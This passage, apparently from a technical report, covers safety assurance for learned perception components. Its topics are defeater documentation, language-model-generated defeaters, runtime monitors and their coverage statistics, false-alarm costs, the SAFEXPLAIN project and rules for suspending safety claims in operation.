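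| Method | Decisions, worst case | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |

These times come from assumptions rather than from observing users. Diemert and Weber assume five minutes for each decision about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about a step, values they say they chose by intuition. With the two faster methods, rating the evidence takes 11 of the 13 or 14 hours. Dempster-Shafer takes longer mainly because it needs two ratings for each piece of evidence. If the user could give both ratings in five minutes, its total would fall to about 15 hours.

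Five minutes also seems far too short to assess the evidence behind a learned component. Checking 1,000 labels at ten seconds each takes nearly three hours, and that resolves only one doubt about one test set. Calculating a confidence score is therefore probably a small part of the work needed to produce a trustworthy one. The study doesn't include subjective logic.

### Recording doubts, and having a language model write them

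A defeater is of little use if a later reviewer can't tell what it meant or why someone dismissed it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and derives 16 criteria for documenting defeaters. It uses these criteria to design a card that records what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the team has responded. The card also records the defeater's status, the limits of any remedy and the risk that remains.

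One of their cards concerns a drone that combines radar, a camera and radio signals from other aircraft to avoid collisions. The safety argument assumes that using several sensors makes detection more reliable. According to the card, disagreement between the sensors can make the drone alternate between "avoid" and "ignore", which delayed its evasive manoeuvres in two of eight test flights. The proposed remedy is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun.

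The card makes it easy to see that this remedy is incomplete, which a one-line entry such as "sensor disagreement: mitigated" would have hidden. It also lists radar clutter and partly hidden obstacles as causes, and keeping the camera away from the sun wouldn't help with either. The card states that the remedy isn't available on all drones and that some risk of missing an aircraft remains, and it marks the defeater as open.

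Gohar and colleagues tested the card format on two case studies and published twelve more cards, but haven't yet studied how other people use it. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team fills its safety case with easy defeaters and leaves out the serious ones. Cards may make this harder to hide, but a long list of resolved defeaters can still give a false impression of rigour.

Language models can produce many defeaters. In an earlier study by Viger and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote 172 for two safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. One useful defeater was that the collider relied on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam losses. In a weaker one, GPT-4 wrote that the effectiveness of a "black box" radar and machine-learning system was uncertain, but did not identify the claim this threatened.

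Two reviewers rated how clearly each defeater stated what was wrong, where and why, from 0 (missing) to 2 (specific and reasonable). They agreed poorly, with Cohen's kappa ranging from −0.02 to 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) tried to replace these ratings with a classifier. They trained it mainly on defeaters whose ratings the reviewers agreed on and tested it on 92 others, most of which the reviewers had disagreed about. They report an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect, and conclude that the method reduces subjectivity.

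The results don't support this conclusion. The score of 0.84 appears to count a rating as correct if it matches either reviewer. Judged against one reviewer at a time, the same classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.69. It also gave the top rating to 169 of the 184 "what" and "why" statements in the test. The published ratings and kappas imply that always giving the top rating would have matched at least one reviewer on 171 of the 184, or 93%. The classifier agreed with the reviewers more than they agreed with each other, but Rohlinger and colleagues had selected the test cases for disagreement.

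GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones can presumably write better defeaters. A more important limitation is that the ratings measure how clearly a defeater is written, not whether the doubt is justified, so a precise but false objection could be rated above a vague one that points to a real danger. Teams can reasonably use a language model to suggest doubts, because a bad suggestion wastes only the time it takes to dismiss it. Letting a model dismiss doubts is much riskier, because a mistake could hide a real fault.

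### Defeaters for estimates and explanations

An argument that combines failure estimates with explanations has weaknesses that a general list of defeaters would not include. Reviewers could start with the following.

| Defeater | Evidence that would resolve it |
|---|---|
| The camera and lidar fail together more often than the target assumes | Counts of joint misses, or separate tests for each common cause, such as spray |
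| Misses come in runs, so the rate per image understates the rate per person | Tests on whole encounters |
| The test sample doesn't match the operational profile | Independent recordings from the place of use, and a recalculated estimate |
| The labels are wrong, or the classifier supplied them itself | Independent labels for a random sample, including inputs from empty cells |
| The developers used the test set to choose or repair the model | A reserved set, with a record of who has had access to it |
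| The explanation is unfaithful | Randomised weights and planted cues in copies of this detector |
| The explanation names the wrong cause | An experiment that changes only the suspected cause |
| The explanation and the failure estimate use the same images | Explanations for images from separate recordings |
| The evidence concerns an older version of the detector | Repeated tests and explanations after each update |
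| The detector depends on a cue that nobody has listed | None that is conclusive; new recordings and failure grouping can reduce the doubt |

A team can sometimes resolve a defeater about the profile with simple arithmetic. Suppose a reviewer of the shuttle's safety argument notices that the team never recorded anyone at dawn, although 5% of the people on the route are there then. The bound of 0.00038 on the camera's miss rate then covers only the other 95%. To stay within the overall limit of 0.0005, the camera may miss at most (0.0005 − 0.95 × 0.00038) / 0.05 of the people at dawn, which is about 1 in 360. By the zero-failure rule, the team needs about 1,080 encounters at dawn without a miss. Both bounds hold at once with at least 90% confidence, so the team would need somewhat more encounters to keep the original 95%.

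A confidence score would express the same doubt as a lower belief in the claim, perhaps 85% instead of 90%. That number wouldn't show that the team needs to go out and record people at dawn, or how many to record.

If the doubt concerns the explanation, the team can sometimes remove the claim that depends on it. In the shuttle's argument, TCAV supports only the claim that the camera will stay within its limit if the mix of people changes. To defend this claim, the team could train copies of the detector to depend on a feature such as umbrellas and check that TCAV reveals the dependence. If TCAV fails this test, the team can drop the claim and limit the argument to the present mix of people. The estimate for today's route would still be valid, but the operator would need new tests before extending the route to a school or a hospital.

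The last defeater in the table will stay open for any camera detector on a public road. The team can record it as a residual risk and name the person who accepts it. The Nimrod's safety case also contained open items, so the record has to be prominent enough that whoever approves the shuttle is sure to see it.

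## Monitoring the component in operation

A safety argument for the shuttle covers one route, one mix of people and one version of the detector. After release, a school may open beside the route, a camera mounting may come loose, or a road crew in reflective strips may work there for a month. Such changes may make some of the argument's claims false. The University of York's review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* therefore recommends extending the safety case to cover the system in service and logging any violation that would invalidate the case.

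An onboard runtime monitor does part of this work within a fraction of a second. The operator does the rest over weeks by counting events and comparing them with the safety argument.

### From a camera image to a safe stop

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), a conference talk, describes the general pattern. A monitor observes the system and its surroundings, and an alternative function takes over when the monitor detects a violation. Aviation already used this pattern before anyone applied it to learned components, for example in systems that pull a fighter jet up before it hits the ground. For the shuttle's camera detector, it could work like this:

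1. Check the input. Software rejects images that are too dark, blurred or late, and compares the position and weather with the operational design domain.
2. Estimate the uncertainty. Another program estimates how likely the detector is to be wrong about this image.
3. Compare the result with the lidar. If the lidar shows a person-sized object in the shuttle's path and the camera detector reports nothing, one of them is probably wrong.
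4. Decide. A fixed rule, simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods, turns these results into "continue", "slow down" or "stop".
5. Fall back. The shuttle brakes gently and, if necessary, waits for a remote operator.

The comparison in step 3 matters most for people the detector misses, because many monitors examine only the objects that a detector reports. *SAFE*, for instance, computes a set of features for every detected object and uses them to recognise unfamiliar objects. Such a monitor can flag a dustbin that the detector labels as a person, but not a person the detector misses. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) instead checks whether redundant perception components with different sensors agree. Its evaluation was qualitative and used predefined laboratory scenarios, so it doesn't show what share of failures the check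 would catch on a road.

The fallback doesn't have to do everything the main function does. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (2019) points out that engineers could build this "safe track" by conventional methods and get it certified. That is fairly easy for a shuttle, which can usually stop, but an aircraft on final approach needs another way of flying as its fallback.

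### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

The York review distinguishes three problems, using a traffic-sign detector as its example. A Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The network may also fail to learn a sign despite adequate training data, because of how the developers trained it. Comparing new images with the training data can reveal the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one, but not a sign that was common in the training data and that the network failed to learn. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) also classifies monitors by the risks they address among the possible inputs, and applies this classification to aircraft that land by camera.

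The York review uses the term covariate shift for a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), when the correct label for any given input, p(y | x), stays the same. This can happen when a detector trained on daytime data is used at night, a lens blurs, rain is heavier than the designers expected, or a program that expects Celsius receives Fahrenheit.

Most detection methods calculate a score for each input and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold.

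| Method | What the score measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | How low the network's highest class probability is | Unfamiliar objects that the network confidently assigns to a known class |
| Distance | How far the network's internal activations are from those for training images | Familiar-looking images that the network gets wrong |
| Reconstruction | The difference between an image and a compressed and rebuilt copy | Unfamiliar objects that are easy to rebuild |
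| Disagreement | How much the answers of several networks differ | Errors that all the networks share |

Output confidence is the score that takes the least computation, but many classifiers force their class probabilities to add up to 1. A network trained to recognize only people, signs and cars must divide all its confidence among those three classes, even if the image shows a horse. If its raw scores for the horse are 8, 2 and 1, the usual conversion (softmax) gives "person" a probability of e⁸ / (e⁸ + e² + e¹), or 99.7%.

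A common distance score is

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where h is the list of activations for the new image, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations for the training images. The formula measures each deviation against the normal spread. With two independent activations whose standard deviations are 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 in both gives 25 + 0.25. The first deviation is highly unusual and the second is ordinary.

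A detector can be right about an unfamiliar input. SMIRK's safety cage, for example, rejected many correct detections of the construction worker. A safety argument therefore needs evidence of how many of the detector's failures a monitor catches, which a good score for recognising unfamiliar images doesn't provide.

### How much credit a monitor earns

If a component fails with probability p and the monitor catches a share c of its failures, the residual failure probability is p(1 − c). A monitor with c = 0.9 would reduce a miss rate of 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000, provided the fallback always works.

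Establishing c is difficult because only failures provide evidence about it. If the monitor catches all of n independent failures, testers can claim with 95% confidence that c is above 0.05^(1/n), by the same reasoning as in the zero-failure rule.

| Failures, all caught | Lower bound on c | Reduction in failure rate that this supports |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.905 | 10 times |
| 100 | 0.970 | 34 times |
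| 299 | 0.990 | 100 times |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 330 times |

If the monitor fails to catch one of the 30 misses, the lower bound on c, the fraction of misses it catches, falls to about 0.85. A detector that misses 1 person in 2,000 takes about 60,000 encounters to produce 30 misses. If the monitor catches all 30, those encounters support an upper bound of 1 in 20,000 on the rate of uncaught misses, without a separate estimate of c.

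Testing the monitor separately saves effort only if engineers can collect failures faster than they occur in use, for example by adding fog to recorded images. The resulting c applies to failures in artificial fog.

Failures that the monitor shares with the component limit c. Suppose sun glare causes 20% of the camera's misses, and the monitor reads the same washed-out image and raises no alarm. Then c cannot exceed 0.8. If all 30 test failures came from rain and darkness, the team would claim that c is at least 0.905 and understate the residual rate by a factor of at least two. On a route where glare causes half of the misses, c cannot exceed 0.5, even with the same detector and monitor.

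### What false alarms cost

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out that a monitor that rejects every input makes the network safe but useless. The paper proposes a statistical guarantee at two levels. The first is the monitor's confidence when it classifies an input as safe, and the second is the probability that it can classify the next input confidently.

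When failures are rare, most of a monitor's alarms are false. Suppose the shuttle's camera misses 1 person in 2,000, and the monitor catches 90% of the misses and raises a false alarm in 1% of all other encounters. In a million encounters, the monitor catches 450 misses, fails to catch 50, and stops the shuttle needlessly about 10,000 times, or about 22 times for every useful stop.

Needless stops can also hurt people, when standing passengers fall or a vehicle behind brakes too late. If one in ten of the misses that the monitor catches would have ended in a collision, it prevents 45 collisions. The monitor would do more harm than good if more than about 1 needless stop in 220 caused an equally serious accident.

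Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several suspicious images in a row before an alarm is raised. At ten images a second, waiting for five takes half a second, during which a shuttle at 18 km/h travels 2.5 metres and a car at 100 km/h nearly 14. They can also raise the alarm threshold, but then they have to measure c again.

### SAFEXPLAIN: supervisors and explanations in three industries

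The EU project SAFEXPLAIN (October 2022 to September 2025) tried to combine monitors, explanation methods and a functional-safety process. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinated it. The other partners were the research centres Ikerlan and RISE, the safety consultancy exida Development, the mapping company NavInfo Europe and the space company AIKO.

SAFEXPLAIN's *AI-FSM* (2024) describes the process, which is an annex to conventional functional-safety management. The process keeps the V-model, which pairs each design stage with a test stage, and adds steps for learned components. The project also included explanation methods throughout development, which HiPEAC's *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements* calls "explainability by design".

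On board, middleware connects the learned component to a supervisor, a decision function, diagnostics and a safety controller. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the European Commission's summary of the first 18 months, lists three questions about each prediction:

- Does the input differ from the training data, such as a dog in front of a system trained only on people?
- Can the model make a trustworthy prediction here, even if the input looks familiar?
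- Does the input contain enough information, or do the objects overlap too much?

The architecture also distinguishes three levels of reliance on the learned component, which may provide additional safety information, intervene in managing safety, or perform the safety function itself. According to insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025), AI influences decisions in the project's small core demonstrator but doesn't determine them alone.

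#### What the project measured

In *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, Aldomà, Brando and colleagues chain three classifiers for German road signs and give each one a gate, another network that estimates the probability that the classifier is right. If the first gate's estimate is above 0.9, the system uses the first classifier's answer. Otherwise the image passes to the second classifier and its gate, and then, if necessary, to the third. If all three gates reject their classifiers' answers, the system gives no answer, and the vehicle can slow down or shine a light on the sign.

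| Arrangement, on 12,630 test images | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 37.5% |
| First classifier with its gate | 52.7% | 5.5% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| All three with gates | 64.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% | 11.0% |
| All three, always forced to answer | 67.3% | 32.7% | 0% | 32.7% |

The first gate held back 4,038 of the first classifier's 4,738 errors, so c was about 0.85, but it also held back 1,234 of the 7,892 right answers. The second and third classifiers then answered 1,739 of the images that the first gate had held back and got 303 of them wrong, which made the system more useful but less safe than with the first gate alone.

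The gates also became less reliable along the chain. Each let an answer through only when its estimated probability that the answer was right exceeded 90%. Of the answers let through, 90.5% were right at the first gate, 87.7% at the second and 67.0% at the third. This decline is plausible because the third gate received only the images for which the first two had let no answer through.

Aldomà and colleagues note that the method would also work with more accurate classifiers, but the value of c might not carry over. Their classifiers were tiny networks, and the gates were larger and better suited to images. A gate can easily catch mistakes that it wouldn't make itself. A good detector makes fewer mistakes, and they are probably harder for a gate to recognise.

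Another branch of the project runs a network two or three times on slightly altered copies of an image, for example with added noise. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* compares the results by meaning instead of requiring identical numbers, to tolerate model errors as well as random hardware faults. The comparison can't catch an error that occurs in every copy, such as a person the detector overlooks each time, because the results still agree.

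#### What the project demonstrated

The three demonstrators show that the parts work together. SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025) describes a car in the CARLA driving simulator, where one program detects lanes and objects, another applies fixed rules for braking and collision warnings, and a third monitors the quality of perception. AI-on-Demand Platform's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes the rail case, which concerns people and obstacles on the track and in the way of the train's doors.

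In the space case, a spacecraft estimates a satellite's position and orientation from camera images as it approaches. AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* reports that the diagnostics detected every anomaly in a live demonstration of a simulated approach, which included sensor noise, delayed images and deliberate disturbances of the model. If there was one anomaly of each kind, detecting three out of three would support only a c above 0.37. The team also chose the anomalies itself, and an anomaly isn't necessarily a failure. A simulated approach is far from enough to establish AIKO's conclusion that intelligent and explainable autonomy in space is "a deployable reality".

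#### What the assessors judged

According to Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *SAFEXPLAIN*, the project planned to have both exida and subcontracted outside experts review its solutions. Exida had relevant expertise but, as a project partner, wasn't independent. It also wrote the project's catalogue of driving, rail and space scenarios. CORDIS reports that "relevant entities" had assessed the safety lifecycle positively by March 2024, but it doesn't name them or give their criteria.

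*Alignment and complementarity between AI-FSM and ASPICE MLE* (2025) compares the project's process, as applied in the rail demonstrator, with the machine-learning part of ASPICE, a model that the car industry uses to assess how suppliers develop software. It finds strong compatibility "with some warning and limitations", and adds that a high-level match isn't enough without a comparison of individual practices and documents.

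This is a judgement about how the engineers worked, and it doesn't include a failure probability for the rail detector or a value of c for its supervisor. The same limit applies to the first certification under ISO/PAS 8800 by TÜV Rheinland (2026), which covers the management processes of a development centre at the Chinese car maker Dongfeng. A good process makes careful evidence more likely, but a safety argument still has to contain that evidence.

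### Why railways still keep AI out of safety functions

Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), who all work for the train maker Alstom, are much more reserved in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They state that railways currently use AI only where safety doesn't depend on it. One reason they give is that the typical accuracy target for models is 80–99%, while the strictest safety integrity level, SIL 4, allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours per function.

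These figures use different units, so they aren't enough to settle the matter. Suppose a train meets an obstacle once in 10,000 hours and the detector misses 1 obstacle in 100. That makes one missed obstacle per million hours, more than 100 times too many for SIL 4. A monitor could in principle close this gap if c were above 0.99, but showing this would require at least 299 independent failures, all caught by the monitor. At this rate, that many failures would occur naturally only over about 300 million hours of operation. The Alstom team's conclusion therefore still holds when the units are matched, mainly because nobody can collect the evidence.

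One recommendation is to combine robustness, a defined operational design domain and explanations in one system. For some networks, a certificate proves that no change to a particular input below a given size can alter the output. The system can use this certificate as a runtime monitor by triggering a fallback when that size is too small. The operational design domain can also supply checks. For a camera that inspects welds, experts set limits on brightness, rotation (30 degrees either way) and shift (5 millimetres), but no such short list exists for a railway line.

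Lefebvre Renard and colleagues want engineers to use local explanations to understand each prediction in production. But they also warn that explanations computed after training only represent a model's reasoning, and that the only safe way to get a trustworthy explanation at present is to use a model that people can read directly. Until that changes, their system could use explanations for diagnosis but shouldn't use them to overrule an alarm.

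### Explanations during operation

An explanation is useful in operation only if somebody can act on it in time. At 50 km/h, a driver who studies a heatmap for two seconds travels 28 metres. If one run of the network takes 10 milliseconds, computing a LIME explanation that needs 1,000 runs takes another 10 seconds on the same hardware, unless that hardware can process many inputs at once.

A remote operator has more time once the shuttle has stopped, and might use a heatmap to see why the monitor raised the alarm. But a plausible heatmap could lead the operator to dismiss a correct alarm. The camera image and the lidar data are better evidence of whether someone is in the way.

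Conditions are more favourable in industrial control rooms, where operators often have minutes rather than seconds to respond. Prototypes from EXPLAIN, a project supported by the European research programme ITEA, include anomaly detection for these operators. For vehicles, the most natural users are maintenance engineers and accident investigators, who can compare hundreds of alarms, edit the images and run the network again.

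An explanation could also serve as the alarm. For example, a heatmap that highlights the background could trigger the fallback. The evidence for this is poor, because SAFARI found errors that explanations did not reveal, and the NVIDIA team found that written reasoning was a weak warning. Neither study compared its explanations with a plain uncertainty score, so neither shows which is better.

In *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*, Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues describe their SafetyCage framework, which first uses a separate detector to flag predictions that look untrustworthy, then explains only those. This order makes sense because, as they note, most such detectors don't reveal the root cause of a mistake.

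Researchers could use the road-sign gates to test fairly whether explanations work as alarms. The first gate let through 700 errors and 6,658 right answers. Suppose a score derived from heatmaps caught 140 of these errors but also held back 67 of the right answers. Researchers should then raise the gate's own threshold until it also holds back 67 more right answers, and count how many more errors it catches. If the higher threshold catches at least 140 more, the heatmaps add nothing as an alarm.

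### When to suspend a claim

The monitor's log, the lidar and the maintenance records can show that part of the safety argument no longer holds. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, offers companies this kind of continuous argumentation, in which they monitor assumptions and safety indicators and revise the argument accordingly. CUBICS, with its separate record for each situation, is one way to do the updating. An operator also needs rules for what should happen when the numbers get worse. For the shuttle, they could look like this:

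| Claim | What the operator counts | Suspend the claim after |
|---|---|---|
| The camera misses at most 1 person in 2,000 | People whom only the lidar finds, in the latest 20,000 encounters | 5 |
| Few enough people wear strips for the camera to stay within its limit | People with strips among the latest 2,000 | 33 |
| The camera and lidar both miss at most 1 person in a million | Confirmed cases in which neither reacted | 1 |
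| Conditions resemble those in the tests | Monitor alarms in the latest 10,000 encounters, where the tests predict 100 | More than 130 or fewer than 70 |
| The test results apply to the installed detector | Changes to the network, camera or mounting | 1 |

The thresholds in the first two rows depend on where the burden of proof lies. A camera at its limit would miss 10 people in 20,000 encounters on average, so it would take about 17 misses to show fairly convincingly that the camera is worse than that. But a safety argument requires evidence that the camera is good enough. After 5 misses, the latest data no longer provide that evidence, because the 95% upper bound is 0.00053, above the limit of 0.0005. A camera that performs as well as it did in the original tests would reach 5 misses by chance in about one period out of 27, which seems a tolerable rate of false alarms.

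In the fourth row, a fall in alarms matters as much as a rise, because a monitor that suddenly stops raising alarms may have lost its input.

If both sensors miss a person, no on-board count includes that person. If heavy spray blinds the camera and the lidar at the same time, the figure in the first row may even improve. The operator therefore needs reports from outside the system, such as complaints, emergency calls and regular human checks of randomly chosen recordings.

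Staff should know in advance what to do when a claim is suspended. The York review recommends an update strategy that defines the immediate response to an alert, how to assess its impact and how to correct the problem. The shuttle, for example, could immediately slow to walking pace with an attendant on board, under a separate argument that the team prepared before release.

Retraining then means checking the claims about the detector again. In *D7.5* (Europe's Rail, 2026), a rail-specific detector recognised trains in difficult test scenarios where the general-purpose original had failed completely, but it was slightly worse at recognising people. An operator who looked only at average performance could install the new detector and weaken the claim that it recognises people, which is the most important claim at a station platform.

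Revising the safety argument takes longer than detecting the change. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues consider drift detection feasible but describe change management after retraining as long and costly. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), written for driverless trains, lists automatically adapting the safety case to new data or a new operational design domain as an open challenge. Meanwhile, every day of suspension costs the operator money, so the thresholds should be fixed before release and applied by someone who isn't responsible for keeping the shuttle on schedule.
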